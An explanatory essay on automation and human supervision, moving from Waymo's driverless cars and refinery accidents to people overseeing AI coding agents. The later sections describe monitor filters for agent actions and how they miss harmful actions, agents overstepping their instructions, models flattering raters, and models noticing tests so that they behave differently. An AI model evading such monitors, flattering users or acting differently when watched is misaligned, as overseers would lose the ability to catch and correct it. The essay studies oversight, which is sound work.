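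The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers. Including them is appropriate for estimating how Waymo's cars affect total harm, since these people are on the road. But the comparison doesn't show that the cars drive better than a careful, sober person, and their advantage over such a person is probably smaller. IIHS called for a better system for tracking safety as the technology spreads.

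### Recalls, remote assistants and stopped fleets

With no driver in the car, the remaining errors come from the software, the support staff and the way the whole fleet responds to unusual events. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and the software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Two human drivers might have made the same mistake, but two cars running identical software were far more likely to. Waymo then corrected the error across its fleet with a single software recall.

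Software fixes don't always work the first time. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded at least 19 cases, including several after an update meant to fix the problem.

Waymo's cars can ask a remote assistant for help. The assistant answers a question or suggests a route but doesn't steer, and the software decides what to do with the reply. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Because the car calls them when it needs help, assistants don't have to keep watch through long periods when little happens, a task Bainbridge thought impossible. But they have to understand a street scene through a camera within seconds.

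Remote assistants can make mistakes. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered no, although they were, and the car drove past. The car had stopped correctly, so human error moved from the driver's seat to an assistant in another state.

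Remote assistance also depends on cars needing help at different times. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a request for an assistant to confirm. The company said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. However, so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and waiting cars blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service.

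A cautious rule from when the fleet was small caused this jam. Suppose 70 assistants each answer two requests a minute. They can handle 140 a minute, which is ample when 3,000 cars each send one request an hour. If 500 cars each send one every minute, the queue grows by 360 a minute. People driving during a power cut make mistakes at scattered junctions, but they don't all stop and wait for the same office. Crash rates per mile miss most of the harm from these events, such as a delayed ambulance.

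Waymo's results don't necessarily apply to other driverless cars either. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, as its designers intended after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet because the software had not detected that she was underneath. Almost any human driver would have stayed put or got out to look.

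### What differs besides the driver

Waymo's cars differ from partially automated cars in much more than the lack of a supervising driver, so Waymo's record and the disappointing results for partial automation don't show that supervising drivers are useless. Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as well as radar and cameras, while Tesla's FSD uses cameras alone. Waymo drives in areas it has mapped in detail, and a company maintains its cars. Tesla's customers use FSD almost anywhere, in cars they look after themselves. The Nissans and BMWs in the insurance studies are older still, and their systems were never meant to drive without help. Waymo also relies more on practice in simulation to train its system, while Tesla relies more on examples of good driving.

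A fair test would compare the same car on the same streets with and without a supervisor. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) comes fairly close. It covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019, nearly all with a trained driver watching. The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts. The researchers also simulated what would have happened if the drivers had not taken over, and found 29 more. On this evidence, the drivers prevented one contact every 210,000 miles, or about 60% of those that would otherwise have occurred.

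A trained supervisor made Waymo's cars safer in 2019, even though most of the 47 contacts would have been minor. The estimate depends on Waymo's simulations, and it is weak evidence of how well an ordinary owner would supervise after months of uneventful trips. It is also out of date, and if today's software makes far fewer errors, a supervisor may no longer be worth having.

Tesla may eventually provide a more direct comparison, because it is building a robotaxi service on the same technology that its customers supervise. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 cars, which is still small, and opens a review of a petition alleging that they speed past schools. The four reports behind it include no crashes, and NHTSA has not decided whether to investigate. Many people also speed past schools, but a supervising driver could have braked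 when the car did not.

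## Who handles the rare fault? Process plants

A driverless car can usually pull over when it meets something it can't handle. A refinery, chemical plant or power station may hold tonnes of hot, flammable or pressurised material, and stopping it safely can take hours. Serious faults are also so rare that an operator may see a particular one only once in a career, or never.

Control in these plants has four layers. A control loop measures one quantity, such as the level in a tank, and moves a valve to keep it near a target. Alarms alert operators when a measurement crosses a limit. The operators work out what is wrong, change the targets and, if necessary, move the valves themselves. A separate shutdown system, ideally with its own sensors and valves, stops the process when a measurement reaches a dangerous level, whatever the loops and operators are doing.

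Nearly all of this is engineered automation, but a few controllers have copied plant operators. The earliest of them lets us compare copying what a person does with copying what the person says.

### A steam engine and its operator

In the early 1970s Ebrahim Mamdani and his student S. Assilian, at Queen Mary College in London, wanted a computer to learn from a person how to run a model steam engine. The computer had to keep the boiler pressure and engine speed on target by adjusting the heat and throttle. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, Assilian describes how the first attempt failed.

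That attempt was behavioural cloning, though it was not called that. Every ten seconds Assilian read the state of the engine and chose a change in heat and throttle, while a program estimated which action he was most likely to take in each state. After many days of training, the program still controlled the engine badly. Assilian mainly blamed his own inconsistency. On three days he had started the engine from the same state and taken it along quite different paths. The engine responded slowly, and fatigue and frustration sometimes led him to change his strategy just to get the job done.

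This result counts against the view that copying removes random error, because Assilian's policy shifted too much for the right action to stand out. He later trained similar programs on a perfectly consistent teacher, a computer controller that followed written rules. They learned its throttle policy almost exactly but still got about 15% of its heat decisions wrong. When the pressure was just below target and rising fast, the controller cut the heat to avoid overshooting, but the programs increased it.

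After the programs failed to learn from him, Assilian had written down the rules he would have followed at the controls, 11 for the heat and 11 for the throttle. One rule was, in effect, to raise the heat a little if the pressure was a little below target and either steady or drifting slowly away. He converted phrases like "a little" into numbers with fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be partly true. After some tuning, the rules controlled the engine about as well as a conventional controller based on a mathematical model of it. Mamdani and Assilian (1999) called the strategy "far better than expected" in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, first published in 1975.

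Because of the tuning, the final controller wasn't a pure copy. At first the pressure wandered around its target. Using a log of which rules had produced each action, Assilian found one that did nothing when the pressure was slightly off target, even if the pressure was moving further away. He could find and rewrite that rule, which he couldn't have done with a habit encoded in a table of probabilities.

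Bratko's students had the opposite experience with pole balancing. They couldn't write down rules that worked, but recordings of one student balancing the pole produced good controllers. The likely reason is that a falling pole requires reflexes, while a steam engine gives a person time to reason. Written rules should therefore suit slow plants better than they suit driving.

### From free lime to fuel

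A cement kiln is a long rotating tube that heats ground limestone and other minerals until they form lumps called clinker. Its hottest zone is hard to measure, and early attempts to control kilns with mathematical models gave disappointing results, according to the patent *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up*. In the mid-1970s the Danish company F.L. Smidth began turning kiln operators' experience into fuzzy rules instead. Two of its engineers, Holmblad and Østergaard, published the best-known account of this work.

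UNIDO's *Kiln Control* (1980), a seminar paper from the same company, explains a simplified version with two measurements, free lime and torque. Free lime is lime that hasn't combined with the other ingredients, and a high value means the clinker needs more heat. Torque is the turning force the kiln needs, and it tends to fall as the hot zone cools. The table shows the change in fuel, in litres per hour, for each combination.

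| Free lime | Torque rising | Torque steady | Torque falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | +150 | +300 |
| OK | −150 | 0 | +150 |
| Low | −300 | −150 | 0 |

Suppose free lime is 1.1% and the torque is falling slightly. The controller first rates how well each word fits, from 0 to 1. "High" fits the free lime at 0.85 and "OK" at 0.07, while "steady" fits the torque at 0.75 and "falling" at 0.08. Each rule then counts only as much as the weaker of its two conditions:

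- high and steady counts 0.75, which adds 0.75 × 150, or about 113 litres;
- high and falling counts 0.08, which adds 0.08 × 300, or 24 litres;
- OK and falling counts 0.07, which adds 0.07 × 150, or about 11 litres.

The other rules add nothing, so the controller raises the fuel by 148 litres per hour. With ordinary rules, the correction would jump from 150 to 300 litres as soon as the torque crossed the line between steady and falling, whereas the fuzzy rules change it gradually.

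The main gain seems to have been consistency. Skjøth (1984) reported that fuzzy control of a 1,500-ton-a-day kiln in Oregon reduced its fluctuations and made decisions depend less on each operator's philosophy. But according to the UNIDO paper, the computer was "certainly not any better" than an experienced operator, and was useful mostly for taking over dull work.

Claims about fuel are harder to assess. Haspel (1992), in *ABB‐LINKMAN Classic Controls Cement Kiln Like an Expert*, says that a rival rule-based system, installed in 42 plants, made substantial savings. How much of the savings came from the controller depends partly on when operators left it on. If they switched it off whenever the kiln ran badly, its results would come from the easier hours, much as Tesla's figures leave out difficult roads where drivers take over. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators switched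 to manual at night unless a manager was present.

Copied rules can also preserve a wasteful habit. Some plants deliberately burn their clinker until almost no free lime is left. Beyond that point, extra heat barely changes the free-lime reading, so the reading can show underheating but not overheating. A controller that relied on it would keep wasting fuel.

### Faults that a loop conceals

Whether its rules come from operators or engineers, a plant's controller can hide a growing fault, as the 747's autopilot hid its failing engine. For example, a control loop might hold a reactor at 80°C by adjusting a cooling-water valve. As dirt slowly blocks the cooler, the loop opens the valve from 40% to 60%, then to 90%. The temperature stays at 80°C, so the temperature alarm stays silent. The temperature starts to climb only once the valve is fully open, so the operators get their first warning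 when they can no longer add cooling by opening it further.

Bainbridge proposed making the automation monitor what it controls for unusual movement. Here, an alarm on the valve could sound at 70%, perhaps weeks before the temperature moved. But engineers have to think of each alarm in advance, and having thousands of them in a plant creates a new problem.

### Milford Haven and the alarm flood

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. Hours later, an explosion injured 26 people and caused about £48 million of damage. A valve had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not drain. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also criticises screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running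 when it should have been shut down.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Engineers call this an alarm flood, and it happens because one fault can push many measurements past their separate alarm limits. The alarms' priorities helped little because the designers had ranked 87% of the refinery's 2,040 alarms as high priority. Acknowledging an alarm takes a second or two, so the operators could have spent the whole 11 minutes doing that without diagnosing anything.

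Two documents now guide alarm design. EEMUA 191, from a British-based association of equipment users, recommends that each operator receive an average of no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running. The American standard ISA-18.2 treats about two alarms in ten minutes as the most an operator can manage. It defines a flood as more than ten in that time, and the rate at Milford Haven was 250.

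To meet these targets, engineers delete alarms that need no response, rank the rest, and suppress those that only follow from another alarm. Plants tend to report the result as a fall in the number of alarms, which shows that operators have a lighter load but not that they handle faults better. Silencing one faulty sensor that goes off every few minutes could halve the daily count without making the next flood of alarms any less severe. Suppression also moves a judgement from the operator to the designer, who has to decide years ahead which alarms won't matter.

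### Texas City

Operators had too little warning, rather than too many alarms, before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how workers restarting a unit after maintenance overfilled a 170-foot tower with flammable liquid. The tower's level instrument covered only a five-foot span near the bottom.

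The night shift filled the tower until the instrument read 99%. The liquid had actually reached 13 feet, about four feet above the highest level the instrument could measure. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on all morning, but crews routinely overfilled the tower, so neither the alarm nor the reading seemed unusual. A second, independent alarm should also have sounded but didn't, and nobody noticed. The operator who had filled the tower left about an hour early. His colleague in the main control room, who hadn't done the work, could tell the next shift little beyond one line in the logbook: "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with."

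The day operator misunderstood an instruction about where to send the product and closed the tower's outlet valve. Liquid then flowed in for three hours with little or none leaving. By 1:04 p.m. the level had reached 158 feet, but the instrument showed 7.9 feet and falling. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed, so the false reading seemed plausible. Minutes later the tower overflowed into a vent stack, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapour.

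The flow in and the flow out appeared on separate screens, and the computer didn't compare them, though it easily could have. About 20,000 barrels a day were going in, and even the faulty outflow meter showed only about 4,100 coming out, a difference of roughly 2,000 barrels over three hours. The Board points out that the screens at Milford Haven had lacked the same calculation, and that British investigators had recommended it in 1997.

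At Texas City, people were running the start-up largely by hand and had left some automation off, so the accident doesn't fit neatly into the view that automation moves error to handover. The written procedure called for the outlet valve to be on automatic, with a target level of 50%. The instrument never read that low during the morning, so working automatic control would probably have kept draining the tower. The furnace's protective shutdown system gave operators a reason to overfill the tower. They preferred a higher level because a sudden drop could starve the furnace of liquid, and the system would then have stopped the start-up.

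Staffing made recovery less likely. One person was controlling three units, a job that BP had estimated would take 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when the units were running steadily. The Board cites a study in which disturbances more than doubled operators' workload. This operator was also managing a start-up and had worked 29 days in a row, and his only experienced supervisor had left that morning because of a family emergency. Managers tend to plan for ordinary days, when automation can make such a job look manageable for one person.

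### Leaving the fastest decisions to a machine

No automatic system cut off the flow into the tower when the level became dangerous. Bainbridge had argued that where a fault can become a disaster within seconds, the response must be automatic, and that if engineers can't make it reliable and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower faults, well-practised manual responses can give operators time to think.

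A shutdown system does very little, so it is easier to check than a system that runs the whole plant. In a common design, three sensors measure the same pressure, and the system triggers a shutdown when any two agree that it is too high. A single faulty sensor therefore can't prevent a shutdown or cause one. Designers have to guard against false shutdowns as well as missed ones, because false shutdowns cost money and restarting a plant is dangerous.

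Human error can still disable the system, but it does so earlier. A designer may set the limit too high, or a technician may miscalibrate all three sensors in the same way. Because the system does nothing for years, a failure can stay hidden until the next test. If hidden failures occur at a rate λ per year and technicians test every τ years, the chance that the system won't work when needed is roughly

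p = λτ/2

since a failure has, on average, gone unnoticed for half the time between tests.

In an invented example, λ is 0.02 and a dangerous fault occurs once every ten years. With yearly tests, p is 0.01 and an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If technicians sign for yearly tests but do them only every five years, p rises to 0.05 and the interval falls to 200 years. If they test every year but someone bypasses the system for 18 days a year, to work on a sensor or avoid a false shutdown, the interval falls to about 170 years. An operator who had to respond in seconds, and failed one time in ten, would allow an accident every 100 years. Even the badly kept system has fewer accidents than that, so total harm has fallen although the errors have moved.

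People sometimes sign for checks that were not completed. Before the Texas City start-up, technicians had begun checking the critical alarms when a supervisor told them there was no time to continue. The supervisor then initialled the form to say that the checks were finished. BP also knew that the level instrument needed repair and had postponed the work until after the start-up.

People can also undo an automatic response that worked. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds of the initial fault. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators, misled by an instrument reading that indicated too much water, cut back the flow, and about half the core melted. The operators made this mistake after the automatic systems had responded quickly and correctly, but they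 would have needed the same power to intervene if the pumps had malfunctioned.

### No equivalent of the airline record

Process plants have no accident rate comparable with fatal accidents per million flights. Plants differ too much for a year at a small chemical works to count the same as a year at a refinery, whereas flights are similar enough to count equally. Countries also define reportable accidents differently, and no common record sorts plants by how automated they are. No modern refinery is run entirely by hand, so there is no proper baseline for comparison with automated ones.

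Cost estimates can't show whether automation has reduced the total number of errors. The control-room consultant Ian Nimmo cited an industry consortium's figure of $20 billion a year for abnormal events in the petrochemical industry. That suggests plenty of room for improvement, but the same plants might have lost more with less automation. The evidence from accidents can't settle the question either, although it does show how errors reach design, maintenance and supervision. For faults that develop in seconds, automation has almost certainly reduced the total.

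### Controllers that learn

Newer controllers learn from data or from practice in simulation, and mostly don't imitate operators. In 2001 a system that used a camera to analyse the flame ran a cement kiln for more than 24 hours without human help. But fuzzy logic controllers, whose rules were taken from operators in the 1970s, have outlasted some of the newer systems. Many companies have since gone back to fuzzy logic because it is more robust, according to World Cement's *High level control in cement production*.

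Reinforcement learning has lasted longer in at least one chemical plant. In 2022 a controller from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column for 35 days, moving valves that operators had adjusted by hand. In 2025 Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced that several such controllers were working together at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and reported savings in steam, chemicals and electricity.

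These results cover normal operation. If a serious fault occurs once in ten years, a 35-day trial has about a 1% chance of including one. Until a learned controller has been exposed to such faults, the plant still depends on its shutdown system and on operators who now have even less reason to adjust the valves by hand.

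## Do the findings hold for people supervising AI agents?

Programmers are moving from doing a job to watching a machine do it, as plant operators did decades ago. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers increasingly direct and review its work instead of writing line by line. The news site The Decoder reports that Claude's share of the company's production code was in the low single digits before February 2025.

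According to the prospectus, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day between July and September as in 2024. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution or disclose how much of the code goes into use without human changes, but the volume alone makes thorough review doubtful. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day would now answer for 4,500. Reading them all at 300 lines an hour would take 15 hours a day, so either the engineer skims or other software does much of the checking.

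The shift extends beyond Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code. The company found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

AI agents built on language models partly imitate humans, because those models first learn from text that people wrote, including its mistakes. Evidence about the people supervising these agents therefore concerns systems that combine imitation and engineering, whereas most of the older findings come from engineered autopilots and control loops.

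### What users do as they gain experience

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users grant 93% of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue", when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention, because if 93% of the requests were sensible, a perfect supervisor would grant 93% of them too. It would be more useful to know what share of the harmful requests people grant, which can't be worked out from the approval rate alone.

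Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people's supervision of an agent changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic thinks this is because beginners check each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

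That pattern is more encouraging than the one among the Volvo drivers who took their hands off the wheel more as the weeks passed. Simple complacency should reduce both approvals and interruptions. Some of the rise in interruptions, though, will be refusals made later, because a user who has switched off approvals can no longer refuse an action when the agent proposes it. Users who last 750 sessions may also have been more careful from the start.

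Like California's disengagement counts, interruption counts rise with the errors people notice and leave out the ones they miss. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Among businesses and developers who build their own agents on Claude, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Checking every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

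Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses resemble a car's request for the driver to intervene, except that the person can take time to think without risking a crash. They can help only with problems the agent has recognised.

### Finding the mistake in an agent's log

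An agent that works alone for several minutes leaves a log of its steps, often with screenshots and summaries. A supervisor who comes back at the end has to search that log for any mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of this task with an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

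In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which happened to six people. Three of them noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

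The second study compared three ways of summarising the log. People recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the gap is only a rough guide. People's explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page, which a tidy account of the plan would hide.

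For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list and tested it against the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. With the new display, people who found an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, and overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. But the percentages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. A row of green ticks beside the requirements may have reassured them.

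These supervisors caught 13 of 24 errors (54%), which would prevent more than half of the harm an unchecked agent would do. Ordinary users will probably catch fewer, because the participants knew that checking was their whole job, spent nearly four minutes on each answer and had plenty of errors to find. Several said they wouldn't check so thoroughly in everyday life.

### Reviewing code that agents write

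Reviewers can run automated tests on code, which they can't do with an aquarium price. But they can also let the tests replace their own thinking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and took an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do.

Companies increasingly give the review to another AI model. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested three sizes of Claude on patches (small changes to a program) that looked right but were wrong. The reviewers passed many of them. In 163 of these reviews, the model named a specific concern about how the code worked, while in 106 it raised no concern. At one setting, the smallest model passed 28 wrong patches, although it had described the defect in 16 of them. It may have passed those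 16 because it judged that the original request didn't require the missing behaviour. A person could recover many of these warnings by reading the comments and not just the verdict.

Comparable counts for human reviewers are harder to find, but there is some evidence that these reviewers face unfamiliar mistakes. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) ran automatic checks on Python and Java functions written by people and by three families of models. Its totals depend heavily on what counts as a defect. The checks flagged 429,247 problems in the human Python code, but nearly half came from a single rule about access to protected parts of a program. Without that rule, the total was close to ChatGPT's. The types of defect differed more clearly. Problems with how parts of a program connect dominated the defects in the human code but not in the models' code.

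The models studied are now old, and newer ones may fail in other ways. If their mistakes still differ from people's, reviewers are more likely to recognise a mistake they wouldn't have made themselves. But reviewers learned where to look from years of reading colleagues' code, so they may look in the wrong places.

### Whether help from AI erodes skill

Reviewers also need to keep their skill at recognising mistakes. The best-known evidence that AI can weaken this skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Such software learns from images that doctors have labelled, so it partly copies human judgement.

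The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Critics pointed out that the doctors had also become busier. The number of examinations, including those with the software, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. The objection is stronger because doctors using the software found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it, whereas randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection. Unless the loss of skill was large enough to cancel that benefit, something else, such as workload or a different mix of patients,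 probably lowered detection both with and without the software. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the highlight, a habit they could perhaps drop.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on a different problem, whether people who learn with AI acquire the skill at all. In the experiment, 52 mostly junior software engineers worked on two short tasks using a Python library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without it. The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding and fixing errors. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but this difference was not statistically significant.

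Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code tended to score below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more. Each subgroup had only a handful of people, and they chose their own approach, so keener learners may have asked more questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered later. The assistant was also a chat window, not an agent that does the whole job. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to affect learning more, which is plausible because agents leave the learner with less to do.

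Both studies fit Bainbridge's worry about operators who never learn to run the process by hand. But neither study involved anyone supervising an agent or measured whether the loss of skill led to more harm. An engineer who understands a library less well might still produce fewer bugs with an agent that rarely misuses it.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further in their August 2026 paper. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities the work requires. In their account, a user wants the task finished but must also act as the safety inspector who might stop it. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the user relies on quick impressions, such as whether an explanation sounds fluent. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work, and so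 becomes worse at judging it.

Mitchell and colleagues add a possible danger that neither Bainbridge's plants nor autopilots had. Companies train models partly on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may reward confident summaries that discourage scrutiny, making later approvals even less careful. This is plausible, since models trained on people's ratings do learn to flatter them, but the paper doesn't show it happening with agents.

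Much of their evidence about lost ability is also indirect. It includes developers' own accounts of boredom and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Most of it concerns people who use AI to do a task rather than people who supervise it. An inspector who reads code closely all day might get better at it. Their case is strongest for people who approve work without reading it, because they practise neither the task nor the inspection.

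They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for authority to act, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that some adaptation occurs, but it can't show that people adapt as fast as agents change.

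An overseer whose performance has degraded may still be better than none. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several web agents that did better with a person involved than alone. The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

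In one of the experiments, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time on their own, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In another, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. The people sorting birds knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong, while those reading reviews overruled it when it was right. Across the experiments, the pair tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

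The experiments predate today's agents, and many tested single decisions such as classifying an image. They suggest, in response to Mitchell and colleagues, that the supervisor's ability relative to the machine matters more than whether that ability has declined. A programmer whose skills fade slowly while the agent improves quickly could end up like the review reader, whose help makes things worse. Total harm might still be lower than when the programmer worked unaided.

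Mitchell and colleagues propose keeping human supervisors but changing their job. Some of the changes resemble the inserted threats that keep airport screeners alert and the periodic manual work that helped people monitor engines. Others are particularly suited to supervising agents. A supervisor could write down a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't anchor it. Employers could have someone other than the person who wants the result approve it. They could also check whether reviews are getting shorter while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve the measurement rather than the review. For example, a reviewer could leave the window open to make a review seem longer.

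### Many quick checks or a few careful ones

Supervisors could also divide their attention differently. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, ten of them harmful, and its supervisor has 10,000 seconds (a little under three hours) to check them. If the supervisor divides that time evenly, each action gets ten seconds. If they have a 20% chance of recognising a harmful action in that time, they catch two of the ten on average.

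Now suppose an automatic filter picks out the 50 most suspicious actions and lets the rest proceed. The supervisor can spend 200 seconds on each, and at that pace recognises 90% of the harmful ones. If the filter selects a share *r* of the harmful actions, the supervisor catches

10 × *r* × 0.9 = 9*r*

which exceeds two once *r* is more than 0.22. A filter that misses three-quarters of the harmful actions would therefore still beat checking everything quickly. One that chose 50 actions at random would not, because it would select only 5% of the harmful ones and the supervisor would catch about one every two days.

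The threshold depends on what share of harmful actions a quick look catches. If a ten-second look caught 60% of them, the filter would have to select more than 67% of all harmful actions. That might be realistic for a command that deletes files, which is easy to recognise, but less so for a subtle error in a calculation.

Real filters may be good enough. Anthropic built one for Claude Code that judges each risky action from the user's messages and the agent's commands. The filter doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't mislead it. In tests, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At those rates, it would pick out about eight of the ten harmful actions in the example and four harmless ones. The supervisor would have time to examine all 12 and 38 others. In Claude Code, the filter blocks an action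 without asking anyone, and calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

The true miss rate may be higher than 17%. The 52 test cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test left out harmful actions that nobody noticed, and a filter might well miss more of those. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up some proposed changes doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. The user who gave the instruction could easily spot that mistake, so the person and the filter have partly different weaknesses.

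Filtering also raises the share of harmful actions among those the supervisor examines, in the example from one in 100 to about one in six. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so the supervisor may stay more alert. But nobody looks at the other 950 actions. A company could require a person to review every irreversible action, regardless of the filter's result. That would take little extra time if only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates.

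### Where the comparison with pilots weakens

Pilots and plant operators supervise machines that can take only a limited set of actions. An AI agent with access to a company's computers can write a program for a purpose nobody anticipated, or combine harmless steps into a harmful result, so its supervisor can't study a list of its modes. Simulator training would cover only a small part of what it might do.

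An agent's earlier errors may still help supervisors predict later ones. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested this using records of programming agents at work and 950 runs of agents on tasks with conflicting demands. In both datasets, a statistical model that included the timing of previous errors made better forecasts than one that didn't. An agent that has misread a file keeps working from that misreading, so one error can lead to the next, much as small mistakes compound in a driving system trained to imitate humans. The analysis was exploratory, and the forecasts for the programming agents rested on only 52 errors, but it suggests that supervisors should watch an agent more closely after its first mistake.

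Copies of an agent share faults, as the two Waymo cars did when they hit the same pickup truck. A flaw in a popular model can appear at thousands of companies on the same day. An AI reviewer may share the flaw if it comes from the same model or was trained on similar text, which makes it less likely to catch the flaw than a second check would seem to be.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of published papers. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the papers' code and found errors there, and one thought a human reviewer wouldn't have looked. But one scientist checked a Claude model's criticism by asking Claude Code, and another agreed with an AI's finding without having gone through all of the code. The AI caught errors that people would have missed, but it also gave them the new task of checking its findings, which some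 were tempted to skip.

An agent may also have skills its supervisor lacks. Bainbridge's point that operators struggle to judge a machine that decides better than they do applies more strongly here than in a cockpit, for example when an agent writes in a programming language its supervisor can't read. The supervisor can still test whether the program gives the right totals for last month's accounts. With no such test, as for a long report on an unfamiliar subject, the supervisor has little to go on except how convincing the work sounds. Some models can also pick up signs that they are being tested, so their good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real work.

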